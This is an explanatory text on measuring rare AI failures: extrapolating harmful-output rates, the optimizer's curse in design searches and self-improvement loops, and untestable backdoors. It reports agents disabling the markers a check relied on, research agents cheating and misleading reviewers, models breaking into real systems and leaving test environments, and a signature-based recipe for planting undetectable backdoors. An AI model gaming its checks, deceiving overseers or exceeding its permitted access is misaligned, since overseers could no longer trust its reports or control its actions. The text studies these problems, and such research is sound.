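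Suppose that in a set of 1,000 test queries, the worst 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−8, and the single worst query has a probability of 10^−4. Along the fitted line, the exponent halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so the forecast is 10^−2 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10^−1 for the worst of 100,000. Even if no query in the test set is likely to cause harm, the forecast can be that a larger deployment will include a query that gets a harmful answer 10% of the time.

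A probability of 10^−8 is too small to measure by collecting answers, so for most of their experiments Jones and colleagues chose one harmful sentence for each topic and calculated its probability from the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word. The 19 topics concerned dangerous chemical and biological substances, and each had 100,000 machine-written queries. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training.

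Jones and colleagues made forecasts from at most 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for larger sets. These sets had 10,000 to 90,000 queries for the highest elicitation probability, and up to 500,000 for the chance of at least one harmful answer, which they obtained by drawing repeatedly from the same queries. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so 1 means a factor of ten. The simpler method in the last column fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

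| Forecast | Error of the extreme-value method | Error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability for harmful information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of choosing a misaligned action | 0.06 | 0.12 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been very far off. Underestimating the highest probability gives a developer false confidence. The method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

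The last row comes from multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Here the 100,000 queries were different instructions telling the model which job to do and what personality to have. Jones and colleagues warn that the sets of questions were small and artificial, and that a model might act differently outside a multiple-choice test.

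They also ran a smaller experiment in which they collected at least 100 real answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key term. The forecasts of whether any query would get a harmful answer more than half the time were right in 75% of cases.

The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even if each query is unlikely to get one. If each of 500,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is over 99%.

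The forecasts require test queries to come from the same distribution as deployment queries, and they do not cover attackers who adapt their queries to the model's answers. They also depend on only ten data points, which may not lie far enough into the tail for the line to be straight. *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* adds that a pattern across different prompts may reflect how harmful those prompts are more than how the model behaves in a given scenario.

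The largest extrapolation Jones and colleagues tested was about a factor of a thousand, while deployed models receive billions of queries a day. The researchers expect the method to work at that scale, but nobody has checked. Unlike the rule of three, the forecast has no confidence level, so it is better evidence that a larger deployment will fail than that it won't.

### Probabilities too small to sample

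Some failures are unacceptable even at a rate of one in a billion. But a record of 10,000 clean tests looks the same whether the true failure probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate such small probabilities from a model's inner workings.

Wu and Hilton studied language models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. Each model received random tokens from one of eight simple distributions and always produced the token to which it assigned the highest probability. The rare event was the model producing one particular token. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then tested four estimation methods on events with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5.

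Two of the methods use *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the event needs two particular tokens in two particular places, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the event has a probability of 10^−8. If the altered distribution chooses each token 1 time in 10, the event occurs in 1% of draws, or about ten times in a thousand. Each token is now 1,000 times as common as before, so each occurrence counts as only one millionth. The estimate is 1% of one millionth, which is again 10^−8. The methods choose which tokens to make more common by calculating how small changes to the input would affect the output.

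The other two methods run the model on ordinary random inputs and extrapolate from its *activations*, the numbers it computes along the way. One splits each set of activations into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder, so 10,000 inputs give 100 million combinations. The method works well only if the two parts are close to independent.

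Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did best and that both approaches beat plain sampling. The advantage is clearest when the event is so rare that plain sampling would probably never produce it.

The comparison made the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted using true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest events as exactly zero because it found no input that produced them. The recombination method avoided this, but its estimates tended to be too high.

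Parulekar and Liu propose a method that divides one very rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a large set of artificial activations and scores each by how close it comes to producing the target token. It then discards those that score below a threshold, copies the rest, randomly changes the copies without letting their scores fall below the threshold, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the set passes each of nine thresholds, the estimated probability is 10^−9.

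On the same small models, this method was less biased than recombination, but its errors varied more from token to token. Recombination did better when the comparison penalised underestimates much more than overestimates, because its errors were mostly overestimates. A developer who cares about safety would usually weigh the errors this way too.

Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates are "not certified bounds". The method relies on a fitted distribution of activations, and some of the activations it finds may not correspond to any real text. The true values are also uncertain, because an event with a probability of 10^−9 occurs about four times in 4.3 billion runs. They have not tested the method on models with more than four layers.

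Importance sampling can also work with complete answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model would answer a fixed query harmfully. The method shifts the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then weights each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. According to Parulekar and Liu, this takes far fewer samples than plain sampling. The result applies only to the chosen query, so a developer would still need to know which queries people will send.

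The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since turned to the more basic question of whether one can beat sampling without running the network at all. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that starts with a formula for the distribution of inputs and calculates approximately how each layer changes it. ARC tested the method on simple networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. In some cases it matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. Using about as much computation as N samples, it also sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30%.

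These networks had random, untrained weights. Training can create patterns in the activations that the method does not track, and ARC expects trained networks to be much harder for it to handle. The result therefore does not yet provide a way to assess any AI system that people use.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to eventually estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until that estimate is acceptably small. Training could also lower the estimate by producing a model whose danger the estimator misses, so the plan requires an estimator that stays accurate even when models are trained to lower its estimates.

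## Why the winner of a search looks safer than it is

Three hundred clean tests are good evidence about a design that the developer picked in advance. They can be very weak evidence about a design that the developer picked because it passed. In the running example, the developer tests a million configurations on 300 scenarios each. Of these, 1,000 never fail, and the other 999,000 fail in 1% of scenarios. The results work out as follows:

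1. All 1,000 safe configurations pass.
2. Each unsafe configuration passes with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so about 49,000 of them pass.
3. About 50,000 configurations pass in total. Only 1,000 of these are safe, which is 2%.

The developer can't tell the 50,000 apart, so whichever one they pick has a 98% chance of being unsafe. The tests raised the chance of safety from 0.1% to 2%. But a developer who applied the rule of three to the winner would claim 95% confidence that its failure probability is below 1%, and would be wrong 98% of the time. This is because the rule's 5% is the chance that an unsafe configuration passes the tests, which differs from the chance that a configuration is unsafe given that it passed.

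Let b be the base rate, the share of safe designs among all those tested. The share of safe designs among those that pass is then

b / (b + (1 − b) × 0.99^300).

| Safe designs before testing | Safe designs among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% |
| 1 in 10 | 69% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% |

The developer usually doesn't know b, and finding a design that passes does little to reveal it. Even if no configuration were safe, about one in 20 would pass by luck, so a search that stops at the first pass would take about 20 attempts on average and always return an unsafe design.

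The result also depends on how often the unsafe designs fail. If they fail in 5% of scenarios, there is only about a 20% chance that any of the 999,000 passes. If they fail in 0.1%, about 740,000 of them pass. Testing therefore removes the worst designs first and leaves those that fail too rarely for the tests to catch. Longer tests catch rarer failures. If each design in the running example were tested on 981 scenarios instead of 300, 95% of those that pass would be safe.

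### The optimizer's curse

Many searches compare graded scores, such as the share of scenarios a design handles safely, and luck then makes the winning score too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. When someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate will on average exceed the option's true value, even if the estimates have no systematic error. The curse is a form of *selection bias*, the error of judging a design by the same scores used to choose it.

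The winner has the highest score, so it scores at least as high as the truly best design. On average, the truly best design's score equals its true value, and no design has a higher true value. The winner's average score is therefore at least as high as its average true value, and strictly higher whenever luck can change which design wins.

The size of the effect depends on the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in a score. If 150 designs are equally good, the highest score overstates the winner's quality by about 2.6 standard errors on average. If each of those designs handles 80% of scenarios safely and the developer tests each on 200 scenarios, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 percentage points, so the winner will score about 87%.

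The overstatement of the winner's safety grows slowly with the number of candidates. It is about 1.5 standard errors for ten equally good designs, 3.2 for a thousand and 4.9 for a million. It also shrinks slowly with more testing, because halving the standard error takes four times as many tests.

### The curse in self-improving systems

When designs differ in quality, the winner is probably better than average, but by less than its score suggests. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) calculated and measured this gap for loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the model receives the current instruction and four examples of its mistakes, and writes four new versions. The loop scores these on a small set of items and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction.

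For the version with the highest score, the measured gain exceeds the true gain on average by

(1 − h²) × σ × κ + E[c].

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is the standard deviation of the true effects of the proposed changes, which describes how much the candidates really differ.
- e is the standard deviation of the random error that affects each candidate separately.
- σ is √(s² + e²), the spread of the measured gains within a round.
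- h² is s²/σ², the share of the variance in those measured gains that comes from real differences.
- κ is the average of the highest of K draws from a standard bell curve, where K is the number of candidates. It is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16.
- c is an error that all the candidates share because the loop compares them with the same current instruction on the same items. Its average, E[c], is zero if the items are new.

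Suppose true effects have a spread of 3 points and each measurement has a random error of 4 points. Then σ is 5 and h² is 0.36. With four candidates and new items, the winner appears to be 5 × 1.03 = 5.2 points better than the average candidate. Its real lead is 36% of that, or 1.9 points, and the other 3.3 points are luck. If the candidates are all equally good, h² is zero and the formula reduces to κ standard errors, as in the example with 150 designs.

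The bias can be larger for changes that the loop accepts, because it accepts only those that seem to help. Suppose a change lowers accuracy by 4 points and the measurement error is also 4 points. The change has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement, and when it does, it appears to raise accuracy by about 2 points on average.

This situation is common because most proposals made things worse. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and task. Hu and Tang used three tasks: sorting questions by answer type (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77), and school mathematics (GSM8K). They estimated an instruction's true quality from 600 items not used in the selection.

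The loops ran on small Qwen models, eight times in each of four settings, in a study whose design was fixed in advance. With 16 selection items, the final instruction's score on those items exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

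For changes accepted in the first round, the formula, adjusted for acceptance, was close on average. With 16 items, it predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points, and the observed overstatement was 9.1. But it was off by several points in individual settings, and it does not cover later rounds, when the loop reuses the same items.

The problem also occurred with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and with GEPA, a widely used program that evolves instructions and returns the one with the best validation score. The table shows results with 16 selection items, in percentage points.

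| System and starting point | Task | Reported gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B loop, good instruction | TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B loop, good instruction | Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| GEPA, one-sentence instruction | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, one-sentence instruction | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, its own best program | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA, its own best program | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 |

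The reported gains are least reliable when the starting point is already good, because little real improvement is left to find but the noise is just as large.

A natural remedy is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. Hu and Tang compared several rules with the greedy one, which accepts any measured gain:

- McNemar's test looks only at items where the old and new instructions give different results, and accepts the new one if it wins significantly more of them.
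- PACE, a published rule, treats each such item as a bet and accepts the change once its winnings reach a set level. This takes at least eight more wins than losses, which is rare with 16 items.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best candidate on half of the items and accepts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half.
- A Bayesian rule estimates each candidate's true effect, using what earlier runs showed about typical changes. If the errors are independent, it accepts a measured gain only above −μe²/s², where μ is the average true effect. With μ = −2, e = 4 and s = 3, the threshold is about 3.6 points.

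None of the rules tested over complete runs reliably beat greedy acceptance. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points lower on average and select-then-confirm 1.6 points lower, though neither difference was statistically significant. The rule based on McNemar's test missed most of the possible gain on TREC. Greedy acceptance may have done as well as it did because a lucky instruction keeps its inflated score on the reused items, so later candidates already need a higher score to be accepted. Hu and Tang found patterns that fit this explanation but did not isolate the cause.

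The comparison measured final accuracy, which is a suitable measure when accepting a bad change does little harm. If a bad change could be dangerous, a developer might prefer a stricter rule, even if it also rejects many good changes.

### Errors that fresh tests repeat

A *fresh test* uses scenarios that did not influence the developer's choice of design, so it removes the part of a score that comes from luck. It does not help if the design scores well because the measure is flawed.

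Suppose that 1,000 of the unsafe configurations in the running example fail often, but in a way the judge never recognises. After the first 300 tests, the survivors are the 1,000 safe configurations, these 1,000 with hidden failures, and about 49,000 other unsafe ones that passed by luck. The developer then runs 1,000 fresh tests on each survivor. Only about two of the lucky ones pass, but all 1,000 with hidden failures do. About half of the remaining configurations are now unsafe, and more tests with the same judge will not remove the ones with hidden failures.

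An example from outside AI shows how large such errors can be. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined programs that assign refugees to cities to improve their chances of finding work. Nobody can observe how a refugee would have done in a different city, so researchers often predict it with a statistical model. Bastani and colleagues built a simulation in which no assignment could beat a random one, but the usual method still estimated gains of around 60%.

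Splitting the data is only a partial safeguard. Choosing assignments with a model trained on one half and evaluating them with a model trained on the other removes errors that come from chance differences between the halves. But both models can share a systematic error, for instance if both make cautious predictions where data are scarce. The search then picks assignments that benefit from the error, and the second model overestimates their benefit too. Bastani and colleagues prove that the false gain can be arbitrarily large even when the models are accurate on past data. Evaluations based on recorded outcomes avoid the problem if past assignments were random.

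The same can happen when one language model grades another. If the grader consistently scores a confident tone as honesty, a search for honest models will favour confident ones, and new questions scored by the same grader will not reveal the error.

A search can also find a design that interferes with the measurement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case from a search over coding agents. When its input was very long, the language model behind the agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes made up its tool use, writing that it had run the tests and they had all passed when it had run nothing. The researchers searched for an agent without this problem.

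The check relied on markers that the agent's code recorded whenever the model really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model must have imitated a tool call. Each agent attempted three programming tasks and could score up to one point per task for showing no imitation, or up to two if the model also used tools in every call.

Over 150 steps, the search produced two promising agents. One averaged 1.67 out of 2 points through real improvements, such as removing invented tool results from the output. The other got a perfect score after only two rounds of changes, but it still had the original problem. Despite an instruction to leave the markers alone, its code no longer recorded them, so the check could not detect the problem.

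A search that returned the highest score would have chosen the second agent. A larger set of tasks would not have helped, because the check would have failed on those too. The researchers found the problem by examining the agent's changes as well as its score. They had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that such cases were more common when they did not hide it.

The faulty agent may not have been trying to deceive anyone. A comment in its code describes the change as a switch to a structured format, which is an ordinary reason to tidy up a log. The change raised the score, so the search would favour it whatever the reason.

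*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites this case to support a theorem about searching harder with a flawed measure. In the paper's model, a number between 0 and 1 describes an agent's behaviour. In each generation, the agent creates several variants, keeps the one closest to the evaluator's target, and learns to move closer still. If the target is wrong, the behaviour still converges to it, and more variants only make it converge faster.

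Suppose the behaviour starts at 0.4, the best value is 0.6 and the evaluator's target is 0.7. The behaviour improves until it reaches 0.6, then gets worse as it moves on to 0.7, but the measured score rises throughout. A developer who saw real improvement early in the search could wrongly conclude that the measure was sound. The theorem assumes that the measure is wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often real measures are wrong.

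Research agents have also found such shortcuts. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment from April in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model with help from a weaker one. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model and told the strong one to choose that answer. On a coding task, an agent found that it could run the code and read off the right answer. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

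Even a legitimate method's results can depend on the conditions of the search. The best method in that experiment closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential on the original chat task. On new tasks, it closed 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Anthropic then tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement.

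### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

A larger experiment from August 2026 had more safeguards against luck and exploitation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that reduce unwanted behaviour in small open models. The experiment covered ten failures: sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs), deception, hallucination, power seeking, reward hacking, social bias, privacy violations, concealing uncertainty, compliance with jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests), and obedience to instructions hidden in documents or tool output.

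Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and a shared leaderboard. It then proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After another model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the trained model. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total.

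The evaluation had three levels:

1. The agents tried to raise scores on three to five *hill-climbing benchmarks* for each failure. They knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions.
2. A *held-out benchmark* helped the researchers choose among the leading methods. The agents knew that there was one, but not which one it was, and they never saw its contents.
3. Petri, an automated audit, tested the chosen method. In Petri, one language model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and another rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst.

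The hill-climbing score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If training raises a model's score from 60% to 80%, the method has closed half of the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so a method cannot win by doing well on only some of them.

The researchers chose methods by their held-out scores, so those scores are also subject to the optimizer's curse. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the held-out benchmark as part of the selection and Petri as the real test. They also report the held-out result for the method that led the leaderboard before anyone looked at held-out scores. That result avoids this bias, and the method beat the untrained model on all ten failures.

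The chosen methods also did better than the untrained models in almost all of the Petri audits, and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the search found real improvements, but the resulting models were not necessarily safe. The average audit rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1 for hidden instructions, but only from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception, which is still in the upper half of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so the audits would miss any failure that it doesn't recognise.

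The audits also suggest that the highest scores were partly an illusion. For these two failures, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard:

| Method's position | Deception | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods near the middle did almost as well as the winners. The optimizer's curse would produce this pattern, but so would real gains that become smaller near the top. Four methods per failure are too few to tell which explanation is right.

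The agents' best methods also beat every idea that 28 experienced researchers proposed, across the seven failures those ideas addressed. But the researchers submitted only 30 ideas and could not revise them, while each of the agents' results is the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the agents' scores upwards. The benchmarks average about 200 test examples. By the earlier calculation, luck could therefore add several points to the best of 150 scores on one benchmark, though combining several benchmarks reduces this effect.

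In one run where agents worked on a single benchmark for hidden instructions, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2% and −12%, the negative figure meaning that it made the model worse. Luck cannot explain the 71%, since the agents had found something that worked on that benchmark and would probably have worked on new questions from it too. Using several different benchmarks made this kind of exploitation harder.

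When a search favours the highest score, its winner will also often be a design that only just passes the researchers' checks, perhaps by luck. In a separate run, 12 agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The easiest way to look safer was to refuse more requests, so the researchers rejected methods that clearly increased refusals of harmless ones. The highest-scoring method, at 48, failed this check. The best method that passed scored 21.6, and its result on the check was exactly at the limit.

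A check on general ability had a similar weakness. The researchers rejected a method only if the 95% interval for its score on some ability test lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. With 200 questions, each interval extends about 6 points either way, so a method failed only if its score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, scores fell for all ten reported methods, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but no drop was large enough for the check to reject a method. If there were no real effect and the results were independent, all ten would fall only about 1 time in 1,000. The results are not fully independent, because the runs share questions and some share a model, but together they suggest a real loss that the check missed.

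After each run, language models checked the agents' records for cheating and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent ran the same method again to try for a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", which accurately describes the optimizer's curse. In ten cases the agent copied a benchmark's format into its training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some methods fell into more than one category. Only one flagged method, a lucky repeat, reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported result. These counts include only the cheating that the language models caught, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

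In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data that would improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% for alignment in Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the search used Petri to choose the winner, Petri was no longer an independent test, so the 65% is open to the same doubts as the hill-climbing scores in the main study.

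### Limiting the pressure of the search

Exploitation becomes more likely as a search selects more strongly for a high score, so one possible defence is to select less strongly. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which starts from a distribution of options that people trust, such as the designs that human engineers would propose. It ranks the options by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its probability in the original distribution.

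This limits the harm from errors in the score. Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution makes each remaining option at most 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the trusted distribution.

The bound holds for any cost, including one that nobody has thought of or can measure. Of all the ways of choosing that keep this guarantee, the quantilizer has the highest expected score.

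With q = 0.01, the expected harm can rise by a factor of at most 100. Suppose that 1 design in 100,000 from the trusted distribution gets a perfect score by disabling a safety check, and no other design scores as high. A million designs will include about ten of these, and a search for the highest score will always return one. The quantilizer picks at random from the 10,000 highest-scoring designs, so it has about a 0.1% chance of returning one.

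Choosing the best of N independent draws has a similar guarantee. A design can win only if it is drawn, so its chance of winning is at most N times its chance of appearing in a single draw. The best of 150 draws so has at most 150 times the expected harm of one draw. The automated researchers' methods do not have this guarantee relative to their first proposals, because later proposals built on earlier results.

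The main objection is that the quantilizer's guarantee depends on the trusted distribution. In the running example, 99.9% of the configurations are unsafe to begin with, so a limit of 100 times that risk is above 100% and rules nothing out. The quantilizer also doesn't correct for configurations that score well by luck. About 50,000 configurations tie for the top score, and a random choice among them has only a 2% chance of being safe.

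A developer also needs to know how often the trusted distribution produces dangerous designs. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 1 in 100,000 designs disable the check would take about 300,000 examples, none of which disable it, and a judge that would recognise one that did. Designs by human engineers may be safer than random programs, but few projects have 300,000 of them to examine.

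The guarantee also weakens quickly if the search has several rounds. If each round keeps the top 1% and generates new designs from what it kept, the risk can grow by a factor of up to 100 after one round, 10,000 after two and a million after three. Evolutionary search gets much of its power from such repetition.

Finally, the bound limits good designs as much as bad ones. If 0.1% of the distribution is safe and q is 1%, the quantilizer picks a safe design at most 10% of the time, even if the score is perfect. A smaller q raises that limit, but it also raises the limit for rare dangerous designs by the same factor.

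## Dangerous behaviour that the tests do not reach

The statistical bounds in the previous sections describe how a design behaves on one scenario distribution. They give no information about situations that the distribution leaves out. Suppose a design passes n tests without a failure, and a share w of its real uses involves some kind of situation that the tests never include. The design might fail in every one of those uses, so the upper bound on its failure probability in use is about

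(1 − w) × 3/n + w.

For 10,000 tests and w = 0.1%, the bound is 0.13%. With a million tests, it is still just over 0.1%, because more tests of the same kind do not reduce w.

Tests can miss dangerous behaviour because of an omission of this kind. They can also miss it because its trigger is too rare or too well hidden to come up during testing, or because the design detects a test and behaves differently in it.

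### Situations nobody thought to include

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) covers four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and an internal research model. Each was taking a cybersecurity test in which it had to find a piece of secret information on a target machine. The instructions described a fictional scenario without internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access to the real internet.

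Anthropic audits every model before release, using a more elaborate version of Petri, the automated audit described earlier. Before the incidents, it had reported milder forms of the two faults it now blames for them, which are biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its surroundings are real, and a reckless determination to finish the task. But the audits did not show that a model would go as far as it did in the incidents. Anthropic had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope.

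A test can also miss a failure because it is too short. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target before it turned to a real company. If the run had stopped after 1,000 actions, it would have counted as clean. Anthropic is now adding tests with thousands of turns, tasks that are impossible as stated, and situations with several agents.

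The gap in the tests may also have affected which design Anthropic released. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. The version without those tasks did slightly worse in the alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable. The company now considers it a mistake to have left the tasks out, and thinks this probably contributed to the model's behaviour. The versions' similar scores on the tested scenarios were weak evidence that they would behave alike in others.

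Anthropic then built simulated versions of the missing situations. The table shows how often four models misbehaved. The first row comes from 150 runs, and "severe harm" in that row includes deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system.

| Simulated situation | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm in an exercise with no permitted solution | 22% | 82% | 31% | 33% |
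| Attempt to leave the test environment without permission | 48% | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attack on a simulated copy of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which are newer than the other two, do much better than Mythos 5. But Anthropic warns against taking the percentages literally. The auditor tries to provoke harmful behaviour, which probably makes the rates higher than they would be in a fixed environment, and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in real use. Whenever a model did severe harm in the first exercise, it had correctly concluded that the situation was fake in some way.

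The new tests also give an uncertain ranking of the models. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, but in the first exercise it did severe harm less often than either newer model.

These tests cover a failure Anthropic already knows about, and the company expects that other gaps remain. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that in October Anthropic disclosed four more types of unintended behaviour on outside systems, including submitting forms the model should not have. Anthropic described their real-world impact as minimal.

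### Triggers that no efficient test can find

Sometimes the tests could in principle include a dangerous input but almost certainly will not. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that someone can hide such inputs from every efficient tester, if standard cryptographic assumptions are true. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

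*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company plants a *backdoor*, which lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved by changing a few of its digits. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the model from an honestly trained one.

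In the *black-box* version of the theorem, the tester can run the model on any input but cannot look inside it. The construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but forging one would take an impractical amount of computation. The company proceeds as follows:

1. Train a model honestly.
2. Add code that checks whether certain unimportant digits of the input form a valid signature.
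3. If they do, give the answer that the holder of the key wants. Otherwise, give the honest model's answer.

A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. Seeing examples of altered applications doesn't help, because a signature for one application is not valid for another.

The rule of three still holds for this model. If only one 128-bit string is a valid signature for each application, a random string has about a 1 in 3 × 10^38 chance of being valid. Even at 10 trillion tests a day, the rate of Google's testing service mentioned earlier, the chance of finding a valid signature is about 3 × 10^−26 per day. The model's failure probability for ordinary applicants is therefore negligible, but this does not protect against someone who has the key.

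In the *white-box* version, the tester also sees the model's code and weights. The signature check would then be visible, so the attacker needs another way to hide a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues found one for two simple types of network that start from randomly drawn weights. The attacker draws these weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden pattern, then does the rest of the training honestly.

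*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to networks trained by any method, provided that the developer obfuscates the network afterwards. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still computes the same thing but is very hard to understand. Companies might use it to protect trade secrets.

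| What the tester can see | Models covered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Everything | Random Fourier features, a simple learning method | A problem about hidden patterns in noisy data is hard |
| Everything | ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random weights | Another problem about hidden patterns is hard |
| Everything | Any neural network that the developer obfuscates after training | One-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist |

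Kalavasis and colleagues also cover language models. Text has no unimportant digits to change, so they assume a *steganographic function*, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text. They call their constructions purely theoretical and leave practical versions to later work.

The white-box theorem also limits formal verification. In a model with such a backdoor, a small change to any input can alter the answer, so a sound verifier will never certify that the model resists small changes. If the verifier were also efficient and often certified models trained by the same method without a backdoor, it could distinguish them from backdoored models, which the theorem rules out. An efficient, sound verifier must therefore fail to certify almost all of the models without a backdoor too.

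The theorems are about an attacker who deliberately plants a backdoor, and they do not show that an ordinary search produces such designs. A random search is very unlikely to assemble a working signature check, and a check that never affects the score gives a design no advantage in selection. An accidental failure may be rare, but nobody has disguised it, so a tester who examines the design may still find it.

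The theorems rule out an efficient test that can clear any model regardless of where it came from. The developer therefore needs to know who could have influenced the search. In the white-box construction for simple networks, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore suggest that the client supply these numbers and require proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. This does not help if the client also relies on the trainer to choose the procedure.

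Further training is not a reliable defence against backdoors, because a version of the signature backdoor can provably survive it. Adding random noise to every input can disable a backdoor, but only if the developer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are.

An attacker may also be able to influence a search through its scores. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, showed that poisoned benchmarks can sometimes cause self-modifying coding agents to write insecure code in similar later tasks.

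### Searching for failures on purpose

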